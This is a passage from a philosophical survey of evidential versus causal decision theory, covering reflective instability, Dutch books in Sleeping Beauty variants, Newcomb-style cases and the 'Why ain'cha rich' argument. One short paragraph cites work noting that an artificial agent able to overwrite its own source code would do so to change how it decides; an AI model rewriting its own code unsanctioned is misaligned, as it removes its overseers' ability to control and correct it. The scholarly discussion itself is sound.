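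The thesis removes his reason to pay. He can rig the device only after a red light, so rigging can't affect whether he sees red at least once. Under either policy, the chance that he sees red at least once is 59%, and the chance that he does so and the coin landed tails is 49.5%. Given that he sees red at least once, the probability of torture is therefore 0.495 / 0.59, or about 84%, whether he pays or not.

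Isaacs and Levinstein report that most philosophers reject the thesis, and they describe one of its stranger consequences. Suppose the captors replace each green light with two green flashes and one red, and each red light with one green flash and two red. A red flash still seems to be evidence of tails. But John is now certain to see both colors at some point, so according to the thesis neither color gives him any evidence.

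They also change the case so that it no longer depends on rejecting the thesis. Another fair coin determines whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse, so John never has the same experience twice. If he sees a dim red light, he learns that a dim red light occurs in his world and can conditionalize on that fact. The result is about 0.867 if he pays and 0.9 if he doesn't.

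The figures are easier to follow for a large group. Imagine 2,000 prisoners who would pay at every red light and 2,000 who would never pay. Each sees exactly one dim light:

| | Would pay | Would not pay |
|---|---|---|
| See a dim red light | 1,090, of whom 945 face torture (86.7%) | 1,000, of whom 900 face torture (90%) |
| See a dim green light | 910, of whom 55 face torture (6.0%) | 1,000, of whom 100 face torture (10%) |
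| All prisoners | 2,000, of whom 1,000 face torture (50%) | 2,000, of whom 1,000 face torture (50%) |
| Average payment | $1.09 | $0 |

Paying makes both colors better news, but it doesn't save anyone from torture. Among the prisoners who don't pay, 90 see a bright red light and then a dim green one. The two lights cancel out as evidence, and half of these prisoners face torture. If they had paid, their dim light would have been red, which would have moved them from the green row to the red row. That would have lowered the torture rate in both rows, because their 50% rate is higher than the green row's 10% and lower than the red row's 90%.

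The brightness version also avoids a more general doubt. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that no way of assigning what she calls pure self-locating credences is ever rationally compelling. If this covers John's uncertainty about which round it is, nothing determines where between 50% and 90% his probability should lie in the original case. With two brightnesses, he only needs to know how often a dim red light occurs on heads and on tails.

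But the new version relies more heavily on John's certainty that he always decides the same way. Paying at a dim red light can only rig a later bright one, so it is good news about the dim light only if it indicates that he pays at bright ones too. For someone looking at a dim red light, a policy of paying only at bright ones gives the same 86.7% chance of torture as paying at every red light, and it costs less. So Isaacs and Levinstein seem wrong to say that John would prefer paying at every red light to policies that treat the two brightnesses differently. John still pays at the dim light because he thinks he makes the same choice at both brightnesses, so he can't regard the cheaper policy as one he might be following.

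### What John wants before the first light

Before any light flashes, torture is 50% likely whether or not John will pay, and paying costs him $1.09 on average. He pays $2 in the 50% of cases where he sees red twice, and $1 in the 9% where he sees green and then red. He would therefore spend up to $1.09 to bind himself not to pay.

Once he sees a dim red light, he wants to pay. Given that he pays and sees this light, he expects to spend about $1.92 over the two rounds, and his probability of torture is 3.3 percentage points lower. Paying therefore has the higher news value if torture is worse for him than losing about $58.

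If the light is green, John has nothing to decide, but he would also be glad then to learn that he pays at red lights, because torture would be 6% likely instead of 10%. So he is like Mary, who will hope that she took both boxes whatever she sees. John can foresee that after either color he will welcome the news that he pays at red lights, though he now regards it as news that he will waste money.

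John's payment is harder to defend than paying not to look in Viewcomb or Optional Newcomb, because it doesn't protect a later choice. If anything, rigging the light gives him another opportunity to waste a dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein also prefer their case to XOR blackmail, because John directly manipulates a signal to get better news, and no one needs extraordinary powers of prediction since John only has to predict himself.

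In Torture, the argument from one-boxers' greater wealth also counts against evidential decision theory, because the people who pay end up poorer and their captors torture them just as often. An evidentialist can reply that John should compare himself only with prisoners who have also seen a dim red light, among whom those who pay do better. The same restricted comparison supported paying the letter-writer, but it is even less convincing here, because 90 of the 1,090 payers who see a dim red light see it only because they rigged it.

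### Two bets and a sure loss

John's reasoning depends on treating a choice at one light as evidence about a choice at another. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) had already used such a link to construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that an evidential reasoner finds individually acceptable but that together guarantee she loses money.

Experimenters wake a woman called Beauty on Monday and again on Tuesday, and erase her memory of Monday in between. A fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is gray or the opposite color to Monday's.

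Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is gray. Then, each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite color. If she accepts everything, she loses 2 however the coins land:

| | Tuesday's room gray | Tuesday's room opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
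| Monday's bet | −24 | +9 |
| Tuesday's bet | none offered | +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

The bet before the experiment has an expected value of 1, so evidential and causal reasoners both accept it. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. Three possibilities are equally likely: it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be gray, it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be black, or it is Tuesday and Monday's room was black. Two of the three include a black room, so she gives "opposite" a probability of 2/3. A causal reasoner expects the bet she is now offered to pay 2/3 × 33 = 22, less than the 24 it costs, so she refuses.

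An evidential reasoner notices that a black room would present her with the same problem. If she accepts in the white room, she can infer that she accepts in black rooms too, so she wins 9 twice if Tuesday's room is the opposite color. Accepting is worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 to her and refusing is worth 0, so she accepts in a room of either color.

Conitzer explains that her calculation includes a biased selection of black rooms. A bet in a black room loses only if Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is gray, but she has ruled this out by waking in a white room. She therefore counts the black-room bets that win and none that lose. Before the experiment, when she can take all the rooms into account, she expects to lose an average of 0.5 × 24 − 0.5 × 18 = 3 by always accepting the later bet, so she would pay up to 3 to bind herself to refuse it.

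Knowing that she will accept the later bets doesn't help Beauty, because refusing the early one would only replace a certain loss of 2 with an average loss of 3. By contrast, Arntzenius's customer, who keeps switching between orange juice and coffee, can protect herself by refusing the first trade. The bookmaker doesn't rely on secret information. He could sleep and lose his memory just as Beauty does, and he could tell her his whole strategy in advance.

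Beauty could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about what she does in a black one. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable unless she has a special reason to think color affects her decisions. If we see someone treat a person on her left kindly, we expect her to treat people on her right kindly too. He adds that we could give Beauty brain examination results showing that color doesn't influence her decisions. The Dutch book only has to work in some cases to be a problem for her theory. It would also be strange for an evidential reasoner to treat her own silence as evidence of another prisoner's silence, but not one of her own choices as evidence of the next.

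### Counting the same awakening twice

Conitzer's case is a variant of Adam Elga's Sleeping Beauty problem. In Elga's problem, experimenters toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. She can't tell the awakenings apart. "Halfers" think that when she wakes she should give heads a probability of 1/2, as she did before the experiment. "Thirders" think she should give it 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

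An evidential thirder counts the additional awakening after tails twice. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, shows this with an example that he credits to an anonymous reviewer. Each time Beauty wakes, she presses Left or Right. Left pays 5 if the coin landed heads and Right pays 2 if it landed tails. Before the experiment, always pressing Left is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and always pressing Right is worth 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2, so she would plan to press Left. When she wakes, the figures depend on her beliefs and on her decision theory:

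| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential halfer | 1/2 × 5 = 2.5 | 1/2 × 2 × 2 = 2 |
| Causal thirder | 1/3 × 5 = 1.67 | 2/3 × 2 = 1.33 |
| Evidential thirder | 1/3 × 5 = 1.67 | 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 2.67 |

The evidential halfer doubles the payoff of Right, because if she presses it now, she presses it at both awakenings. The causal thirder considers only the present awakening, but she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads. The evidential thirder doubles the payoff and also thinks tails is twice as likely, so she gives tails four times the weight of heads when she should give it only twice. As a result, she presses Right against her own earlier plan.

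This suggests that evidential reasoners should be halfers. Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that evidential halfers, like causal thirders, are immune to Dutch books. But Conitzer points out that her proof assumes that Beauty has the same information whenever she wakes. This assumption fails when the rooms are colored. Beauty wakes in a white room at most once, so halfers and thirders agree about the probabilities there. An evidential reasoner still counts her choices in black rooms, and being a halfer no longer cancels this out.

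An agent can double count evidence even if her memory is intact. Paul Christiano imagines an agent who gives a mathematical claim a 50% chance of being true, until a calculator that is 99% reliable shows that it is true. Ordinarily she should now bet on the claim at odds of up to 99 to 1. Suppose that many copies of her elsewhere in the universe face the same bet with their own calculators, and that she cares about their total winnings. If the claim is true, 99% of the copies see what she sees and bet as she does, but if it is false, only 1% do, so 99 times as many copies make the bet if the claim is true. An evidential reasoner multiplies this by the 99 to 1 odds she already assigns to the claim, and accepts odds of up to 9,801 to 1. Before anyone consulted a calculator, she would have wanted all her copies to stop at 99 to 1.

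DiGiovanni (2024, *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*) thinks such an agent makes no mistake. Her evidence makes one possibility more likely, and her choice has wider implications if that possibility is actual. He sees no reason to ignore either fact. If she could commit in advance, she would commit to refusing the bets that together lead to a sure loss. If she couldn't, he thinks she should choose based on what she believes when she is offered the bet, and combinations of choices no longer open to her are irrelevant. He also thinks it is ad hoc to choose one's beliefs about a coin to suit one's decision theory, since nobody is certain which decision theory is correct.

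His last point is a good reason not to become a halfer just to avoid bad bets. But the rest of his defense accepts that the agent is reflectively unstable and denies that this is a fault. Beauty would still pay to bind herself before the experiment. Saying that she no longer occupies that standpoint when she wakes explains why she doesn't keep to her plan, but it gives her earlier self no reason to be content with what she will do.

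### Lost memories and willing ostriches

One could object that John and Beauty lose information, which is one of the defects Meacham sets aside when he tests whether a theory recommends itself. Isaacs and Levinstein don't think losing memory is irrational, but for anyone who does, they suggest giving John a twin, with both certain that they will choose alike. We can suppose that the coin decides the fate of both, that each sees one light, and that neither knows who goes first. A twin who sees red then gets the same 86.7% and 90% as before, because the twins replace the two brightnesses. No one forgets anything, but each would still want to bind himself before seeing his light.

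Conitzer likewise divides Beauty into two women with the same psychology and a joint account. One wakes only in white rooms and the other only in black ones, and the same bets guarantee them a loss. He admits that this is weaker evidence of irrationality, since rational people can do badly as a group. But that usually happens because they want different things, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and these two women want the same thing.

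Requiring acts to be ratifiable would probably stop John from paying. Suppose that his decision, rather than whether he carries it out, indicates what he does at the other light. If he has decided to pay, torture is 86.7% likely whether or not he hands over the dollar, so he would do better to keep it. Isaacs and Levinstein reject the requirement because it sometimes forbids every available act. Evidentialists who favor taking one box have another reason to avoid the requirement, since on the same interpretation they would have to take both. The tickle defense has a similar drawback, and it can't help John as long as he is certain that his choices match.

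Arif Ahmed disputes the word "ostrich", which he prefers to reserve for theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. Evidential decision theory doesn't recommend the pill, because taking it is no evidence that things are fantastic. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill and don't insist on a definition. By Ahmed's standard, John isn't an ostrich either. He pays because, given what he has seen, people who pay are slightly less likely to face torture, not because he wants to comfort his later self. His belief about this is accurate, but he has still given up a dollar for something that does nothing to prevent torture.

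## What the instability costs in sequences of choices

John wastes a dollar or two, but an evidential reasoner who makes several choices in a row can lose much more when her earlier and later selves disagree. She can also foresee the loss. This is awkward for defenders of evidential decision theory, because their best-known argument for it is that its followers end up richer.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

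In 1981, Lewis reported that one-boxers taunted two-boxers by asking why, if they were so smart, they weren't rich. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out a recent version of this argument from Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem get more on average than people who take both, and everyone, including two-boxers, can see this in advance. Causal decision theory therefore commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse. Ahmed and Price conclude that taking one box is rational.

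Wells points out that this argument can't rest on the assumption that the rational choice has the highest expected return. The expected returns here are the news values of the two acts, so that assumption is evidential decision theory itself. He thinks the argument is better read as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer, and supposedly the best explanation is that they choose more rationally.

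Wells offers a rival explanation using a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but yesterday an observer looked at the agent and put the million in the opaque box if the agent seemed to have blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. The one-boxers get rich because the observer gave them better boxes, and they would have had another $1,000 if they had taken both. Even an evidential reasoner would take both boxes, since she knows her own eye color and her choice gives her no further evidence of it. Wells thinks one-boxers get rich in Newcomb's problem for the same reason. If the predictor relies on a brain scan, for example, it rewards people for having a certain kind of brain.

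Wells thinks wealth is sometimes relevant to judging how well people choose. Suppose a distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a $6,000 check in a box if it lands heads, or a $4,000 invoice if it lands tails. People can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who pay lose an average of $2,000, and those who don't gain an average of $1,000. This difference reflects how well they choose, because both groups find the check half the time. Wells requires that the people we compare had an equal opportunity to succeed, so their circumstances, meaning the relevant facts outside their control, must not differ systematically.

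One defense of two-boxers who got $1,000 is that they never had an opportunity to get more. In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed challenges this defense with a Frankfurt case, a thought experiment about free will named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A man does something of his own accord, but someone else was ready to make him do it if he had been about to do anything different. Many philosophers say that the man had no opportunity to act otherwise. According to Ahmed, anyone who agrees with them can't use a missing opportunity to excuse the two-boxers. A two-boxer can still reply that the man did have other opportunities, so the argument limits who can use the defense but doesn't refute it.

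### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Lewis looked for a case in which two-boxers could return the taunt and concluded that there wasn't one. Arntzenius, in *No Regrets*, tries to supply one. Two baseball teams, the Yankees and the Red Sox, play a long series of games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game Mary must make one of two bets. If she backs the Yankees, she gains $1 if they win and loses $2 if they don't. If she backs the Red Sox, she gains $2 if they win and loses $1 if they don't. The average returns are:

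Yankees: 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70

Red Sox: 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

But just before Mary bets, a perfect predictor of her bets and of the games tells her whether she will win or lose. Mary is an evidential reasoner, so if she hears that she will win, backing the Yankees is worth $1 to her and backing the Red Sox is worth $2. If she hears that she will lose, the bets are worth −$2 and −$1. She therefore backs the Red Sox every time and loses an average of $0.70 a game.

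The results for 100 games with each bet show what has happened:

| | Back the Yankees | Back the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| "You will win" | 90 games, +$1 each | 10 games, +$2 each |
| "You will lose" | 10 games, −$2 each | 90 games, −$1 each |
| Average | +$0.70 | −$0.70 |

The Red Sox bet is a dollar better in each row, but most of the Red Sox bets are in the bottom row. Before the announcement, Mary's news values are the overall averages, so she wants to back the Yankees, but she knows she won't once she hears the predictor. She would pay up to $1.40 a game to prevent the announcement, just as she would pay not to look in Viewcomb.

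In Viewcomb, evidential reasoners end up richer than causal reasoners despite the fee, but Arntzenius argues that causal reasoners do better in the baseball case. Their bets don't influence the games, and he assumes that the announcement alone is no evidence about which team will win. A causal reasoner therefore still gives the Yankees a 90% chance, bets on them every time, and gains $0.70 on average.

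This result depends on which facts the causal reasoner treats as fixed. If he divided the possibilities into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", the Red Sox bet would be a dollar better in each, and he would lose money as Mary does. Arntzenius traces the problem to the fact that whether someone wins a bet is correlated with which bet he makes, whereas which team wins is not. He therefore recommends that causal reasoners normally divide the possibilities in a way that isn't correlated with their acts. He makes an exception for Newcomb's problem, where he wants to keep the division into "full" and "empty" despite the correlation. One could also exclude "I win my bet" more directly, because the agent's choice of bet influences whether he wins, and the facts K are those his act cannot influence.

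A more serious problem is that Arntzenius assumes in a footnote that the causal reasoner has no beliefs about which bet he will make. Wells considers a reasoner who does have such beliefs. Suppose he has heard that he will lose. The Yankees will then win if and only if he backs the Red Sox, so his probability that the Yankees will win must equal his probability that he will back the Red Sox. Backing the Yankees has the higher causal value only if this probability is above 2/3, so he prefers to back the Yankees only if he is fairly confident that he will back the Red Sox.

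A causal reasoner who knows how he chooses can't be in this position. His preferences are unstable in the same way as those of the man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo. Wells argues that the causal reasoner would also pay to silence the predictor, since he can't count on betting on the Yankees after the announcement. He would then be no better off than an evidential reasoner who does the same.

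### Which average counts

Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, make two objections to the bets. One is that the example is subtly incoherent. They rely on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe in influencing the past. Once the announcement makes Mary certain that she will lose, it seems that she can decide which team loses by choosing which one to back. If she thinks she is free to make either bet, it is hard to see why she should still think the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning.

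Their other objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population. He counts every bet on each team, but Mary has heard an announcement by the time she bets. Among people told "you will win", those who back the Red Sox do better, and the same is true among people told "you will lose".

Wells agrees that this defeats Arntzenius's argument. Backing the Red Sox is the worse bet before the announcement, but evidential decision theory recommends it only afterward, when Mary expects it to do better. The argument seems to work only if one combines the later recommendation with the earlier average.

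Ahmed gives a similar answer in his 2014 book, where he says that what is foreseeable depends on the agent's evidence when she chooses. In a blog post on that chapter, Schwarz accepts that Mary doesn't do foreseeably worse in this sense, but asks why this is the sense that matters. Comparing the average returns of people who have the same evidence amounts to comparing acts by their news values. The argument from wealth then assumes evidential decision theory, although it was supposed to support the theory independently.

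Schwarz imagines a dinner at which he offers causal decision theorists a five-star menu, and evidential decision theorists a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but this doesn't show that their theory is better, because the two groups had different options. Ahmed and Schwarz disagree about when two people face the same choice. Ahmed thinks they must have the same information, while Schwarz thinks the relevant facts outside their control must be the same. Two-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem by Schwarz's standard, because they are compared only with one-boxers whose opaque boxes have the same contents. Schwarz admits that he can't justify this standard without begging the question, and thinks the same is true of Ahmed's.

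Even if Ahmed and Price's reply succeeds in defending Mary's choice of each bet, she would still pay the $1.40 beforehand. She hasn't heard anything at that point, so even by Ahmed's standard the relevant population includes everyone who will face the bet. In that population, people who back the Red Sox do worse.

### Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells's own case avoids the weakness in Arntzenius's, because a causal reasoner makes the same choice whatever she expects to do. Newcomb Coin Toss starts with the box that contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, depending on a fair coin. After the distributor has filled the box, a predictor predicts whether the agent will buy it for $3,000 or take it for free. The predictor then sets a light by the following rule:

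| | Predicts she will buy | Predicts she will take it free |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the box | Tosses a coin to set the light | Turns the light on |
| Invoice in the box | Turns the light off | Tosses a coin to set the light |

The agent first either looks at the light for free or pays $2,000 to avoid seeing it. Then she either takes the box for free or buys it. Buying it gives her nothing extra.

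Wells calls the evidential reasoner Eva and the causal reasoner Casey. Each knows that she will follow her theory at both stages. Assume that the predictor is perfect, and imagine 400 people who would buy the box and 400 who would take it for free:

| | Buy | Take it free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 100 people, all with the check | 300 people, 200 with the check |
| Light off | 300 people, 100 with the check | 100 people, none with the check |

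Buying the box yields $3,000 with the check and −$7,000 with the invoice. Taking it for free yields $6,000 or −$4,000. If the light is on, Eva's news values are:

Buy: $3,000

Take it free: 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 ≈ $2,667

If the light is off, they are:

Buy: 1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $7,000 ≈ −$3,667

Take it free: −$4,000

She prefers to buy the box in both cases, by about $333. But before she sees the light, her choice is no evidence about what the box contains, since half of the buyers and half of those who take it for free have the check. Buying is then worth 0.5 × $3,000 − 0.5 × $7,000 = −$2,000, and taking the box for free is worth 0.5 × $6,000 − 0.5 × $4,000 = $1,000. Her preference reverses for the same reason as Mary's. Only a quarter of the buyers see the light on, compared with three quarters of those who take the box for free.

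Eva can work this out at the start. If she looks, she will buy the box, so looking is worth −$2,000. If she pays the fee, she will learn nothing and take the box for free, which is worth $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000. So she pays the fee, and would pay up to $3,000. Casey looks at the light and takes the box for free, because buying it would leave her $3,000 worse off whatever it contains. She gains an average of $1,000. Eva ends up $2,000 poorer than Casey whichever way the coin lands. With the check, she gains $4,000 instead of $6,000, and with the invoice, she loses $6,000 instead of $4,000.

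The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Wells's calculations use one that is 99% reliable. If the light is on, he finds that buying is worth $2,900 and taking the box for free is worth $2,700, to the nearest hundred dollars. If the light is off, the values are −$3,700 and −$3,900. Before rounding, the advantage of buying is about $224.

The case needs a much more accurate predictor than Newcomb's problem does. At these prices, Eva buys the box only if the predictor's accuracy is above about 96.8%. The same trouble can arise with a less accurate predictor if the box is cheaper. With 90% accuracy, for example, she would buy it at any price up to about $2,380.

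Wells argues that Casey does better here because she chooses better. The distributor tosses the coin before the predictor does anything, so evidential and causal reasoners find the check equally often. The predictor does treat them differently, turning the light on more often for people who will take the box for free, but the light affects nobody's payoff. Wells concludes that we should reject evidential decision theory.

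### Whether Eva and Casey face the same problem

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which his claim is true. He argues that the example can generate four decision problems, and that evidential reasoners do at least as well as causal reasoners in each, although the evidential reasoners typically have better opportunities. In the second stage alone, for example, people who see the light on and buy the box gain $3,000, while those who see it on and take the box for free average $2,667. But all the buyers have a check in the box, while a third of the others have an invoice.

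According to Weatherson, Ahmed's complaint is that Eva and Casey have different evidence at the first stage. Eva knows she will later follow evidential decision theory, and Casey knows she will later follow causal decision theory. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Ahmed that the two therefore face different decision problems.

This is partly right. Looking is worth −$2,000 to Eva and $1,000 to Casey only because they expect to make different choices afterwards. Casey would pay the fee too if she thought she would become an evidential reasoner before she saw the light, and Eva wouldn't pay if she thought she would take the box for free after looking. At the first stage the two theories recommend the same choice to anyone with the same expectations, so Eva's payment is a sensible response to what she will do next, not a mistake that Casey's theory would have corrected.

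But Eva expects to buy the box because she knows what her theory will recommend when she sees the light, so her expectation isn't bad luck that makes the comparison unfair. Suppose a compulsive gambler pays a friend to keep him away from the casino. The payment may be sensible, and someone who didn't expect to gamble would have no reason to make it, but we would still say that his gambling cost him the money. Similarly, if we compare Eva only with people who expect to make the same later choice, we ignore her theory's effect on that choice, and a test involving a sequence of choices was supposed to reveal that effect.

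Weatherson also answers that in Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer thinks the opaque box is empty and a one-boxer thinks it is full. If different beliefs make a comparison unfair, then the argument from one-boxers' wealth is unfair too.

An evidentialist could try to distinguish the two cases by the news values of the acts. One-boxers and two-boxers agree on the probability of a full box given each act, so they agree about the news values of both acts, whatever they expect to do. Eva and Casey disagree about the news value of looking. By an evidential standard, therefore, one-boxers and two-boxers face the same decision, while Eva and Casey don't. But a causal reasoner has no reason to classify decisions by their news values, so this reply brings back the disagreement Schwarz described about when two people have the same choice.

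Weatherson also offers a case in which the agents' beliefs don't differ in the way Ahmed objects to. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon that has already predicted her strategy for both results hears the announcement and tries to guess how the coin landed:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
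| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone chooses Up after heads. An evidential reasoner chooses Down after tails. The demon will have predicted this, so it will guess tails and she will get 44. If she chose Up, the demon would have predicted Up for both results and would have to guess at random, so she would average 34. Her strategy therefore averages (40 + 44) / 2 = 42.

The version of causal decision theory that Gallow defends also recommends Up after tails, while other causal theories, including Arntzenius's, recommend Down. People who follow Gallow's version average 220 after heads and 34 after tails, or 127 overall. An evidential reasoner would also prefer always to choose Up if she decided before the coin toss, and she would pay up to 85 to bind herself to do so before the demon made its prediction.

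If we change the prize of 400 to any positive amount below 60, evidential reasoners do better on average, although neither evidential decision theory nor Gallow's theory changes its advice. The two theories differ only about what to do after tails, when nobody can win this prize. Weatherson thinks this shows that an evidentialist can't coherently use average wealth to decide between the theories. He doesn't conclude that Gallow's theory is correct. Wells could add that the demon doesn't give the two groups equal opportunities, since only people who always choose Up can win the 400.

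### Binding, and what a foreseeable loss proves

Eva would do as well as Casey if she could bind herself for free. Wells imagines a version in which the agent writes both of her choices on a card and gives it to a proxy, who carries them out while she watches from a soundproof glass cell. Eva would tell the proxy to look at the light and then take the box for free. This plan is worth $1,000 to her, the same amount Casey gets. If her only other options were to pay the fee or to look and choose for herself, she would pay up to $2,000 to use the proxy.

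One could therefore say that Eva loses money because she can't bind herself, not because of her theory. Wells replies that Casey can't bind herself in the original version either, so this can't explain why Eva does worse. He also treats the versions with and without a proxy as different decision problems, so a theory's good advice in the version with more options doesn't excuse its bad advice in the other. He would excuse Eva's theory if every rival theory led to the same loss for agents who can't bind themselves, but Casey's doesn't.

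The loss alone still doesn't show that either of Eva's choices is irrational. She can say that paying the fee is right because she would otherwise buy the box. She can also say that buying it would be right given the light, since buyers do better than others who see the same light. If we judge each choice separately, from the agent's standpoint when she makes it, each can be rational even if the combination is bad. The sure loss in Conitzer's bets raises the same question. A critic needs a further premise, either that a rational agent's choices must fit together by her own earlier standard, or that it is irrational to spend $3,000 on something one could have for free. Casey accepts the second premise, but an evidentialist who takes one box in Newcomb's problem has already rejected similar reasoning about the extra $1,000.

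Some causalists try to keep a link between rationality and wealth. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create in the long run, not how much they have. This fits the intuition that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem merely collect what the predictor gave them. But an evidentialist will ask why she should care about the difference if she ends up with more money.

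Newcomb Coin Toss is therefore better evidence of reflective instability than of irrationality. Eva's case alone shows the instability, without our having to compare her with Casey or decide whether they face the same problem. Before she looks, Eva values looking and then taking the box for free at $1,000. No one prevents her from doing this, she won't forget anything, and her desires won't change. She pays $2,000 only because she knows she would buy the box if she saw the light.

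## Whether causal reasoners are more stable

In Newcomb Coin Toss, Eva, the evidential reasoner, pays to avoid her own later choice, and Casey, the causal reasoner, never does. In Newcomb's original problem, Eva agrees with her later choice, but Casey will pay a fortune to stop herself from taking both boxes if someone offers her the chance early enough.

### Binding before and after the prediction

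Suppose the predictor will scan Casey's brain tomorrow and base its prediction on the scan, with the usual 90% accuracy. Binding herself today to take one box would raise her expected winnings from $101,000 to $900,000. Because binding herself would help cause the prediction, a causal reasoner counts the whole increase as a benefit of doing so and will pay up to $799,000 for it.

After the scan, she will pay nothing to bind herself to taking one box, because the opaque box is already full or empty and the binding would only cost her $1,000. If she is already bound, she will pay up to $1,000 to get out of the binding. It has to be irrevocable, because a predictor who expected her to escape would probably leave the box empty.

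*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) makes the same point about artificial agents. A causal reasoner that could overwrite its source code would do so in advance, so that it would not follow causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem. But if it faced the boxes without having overwritten its code, it would take both.

A causal reasoner binds herself differently depending on when each prediction happens. Suppose one predictor scanned Casey yesterday, another will scan her tomorrow, and each has its own pair of boxes. Today she would bind herself to take both boxes from the first predictor and one box from the second, even if the two scanners are identical. Eva would take one box from each without needing to bind herself.

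Meacham describes a predictor that makes its prediction before the agent is born. A causal reasoner can never influence this prediction, so she never wants to bind herself to take one box. She is reflectively stable in this version of the problem, and she usually leaves with $1,000. An evidential reasoner who had always known what both boxes held could be similarly stable and poor. Meacham distinguishes the two because the causal reasoner still expects people who take one box to end up richer than she does, whereas the evidential reasoner who has always known that the box they take is empty expects them to get nothing.

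The next table shows, for three of the problems discussed so far, whether each reasoner would pay at each stage to bind herself, and what she would bind herself to do.

| | Before the prediction | After the prediction, before any observation | After the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque Newcomb, causal | Yes, to take one box, up to $799,000 | No | No observation before the choice |
| Opaque Newcomb, evidential | No | No | No observation before the choice |
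| Transparent Newcomb, causal | Yes, to take one box, up to $799,000 | No | No |
| Transparent Newcomb, evidential | Yes, to take one box, up to $799,000 | Yes, to take one box, up to $799,000 | No |
| XOR blackmail, causal | No | No | No |
| XOR blackmail, evidential | Yes, to refuse, up to $990 | Yes, to refuse, up to $990 | No |

The prices are based on the assumptions that the predictor is 90% reliable in both versions of Newcomb's problem, and that in XOR blackmail the letter-writer is infallible and the chance of termites is 1%. Another assumption is that the predictor is as good at predicting people who bind themselves as people who don't.

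Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe the turning points as losses of control. A causal reasoner loses causal control over the contents of the box when the predictor makes its prediction. An evidential reasoner keeps what they call "evidential control" until she sees the contents, because until then her policy is still evidence about them. Until she loses the kind of control she cares about, each reasoner will pay to bind herself. The evidential reasoner will pay in more cells only because the observation comes after the prediction in these problems. Without an observation, as in opaque Newcomb, she never needs to bind herself.

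In XOR blackmail, the causal reasoner would pay nothing to change her policy in advance. Before the prediction, her policy does influence whether a letter will come, but a letter does her no harm, because she won't pay in response to it and it has no effect on her termites.

Causal and evidential reasoners both want to bind themselves before the prediction in transparent Newcomb. Derek Parfit describes a similar case, in which a driver finds a man stranded in the desert. The driver is good at reading people and will take the man to town only if he expects to be paid on arrival. Once the man is in town, paying won't cause his rescue or tell him anything new about it. Either kind of reasoner would then keep his money, so the driver would probably leave him in the desert. While stranded, either would therefore gladly bind himself to pay.

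Oesterheld and Conitzer don't think any of this is a strong objection to either theory. A causal reasoner can explain her change of mind by saying that binding used to influence the prediction and no longer does, and an evidential reasoner can say that binding used to be evidence about the contents and no longer is. In their view, an evidential reasoner who accepted her own explanation but rejected the causal reasoner's would be a hypocrite.

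### Refusing information and choosing another theory

Causal reasoners are better than evidential reasoners at accepting free information. They may refuse it in cases like Maher's, but they choose to look in Viewcomb, where evidential reasoners pay to avoid looking.

The remaining test is whether an agent would rather follow a different theory. Meacham finds that causal reasoners sometimes would, as in Satan's Apple, a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time over two minutes, at ever shorter intervals. The first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2 to her, the second is worth 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, and expulsion is worth −10 to her.

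One more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite number, so whatever Eve does about the others, she is better off accepting the piece in front of her. She reasons this way every time, eats the whole apple, and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had stopped after a hundred pieces, she would have had almost 1, so at the start she would give up nearly 10 to bind herself to stop.

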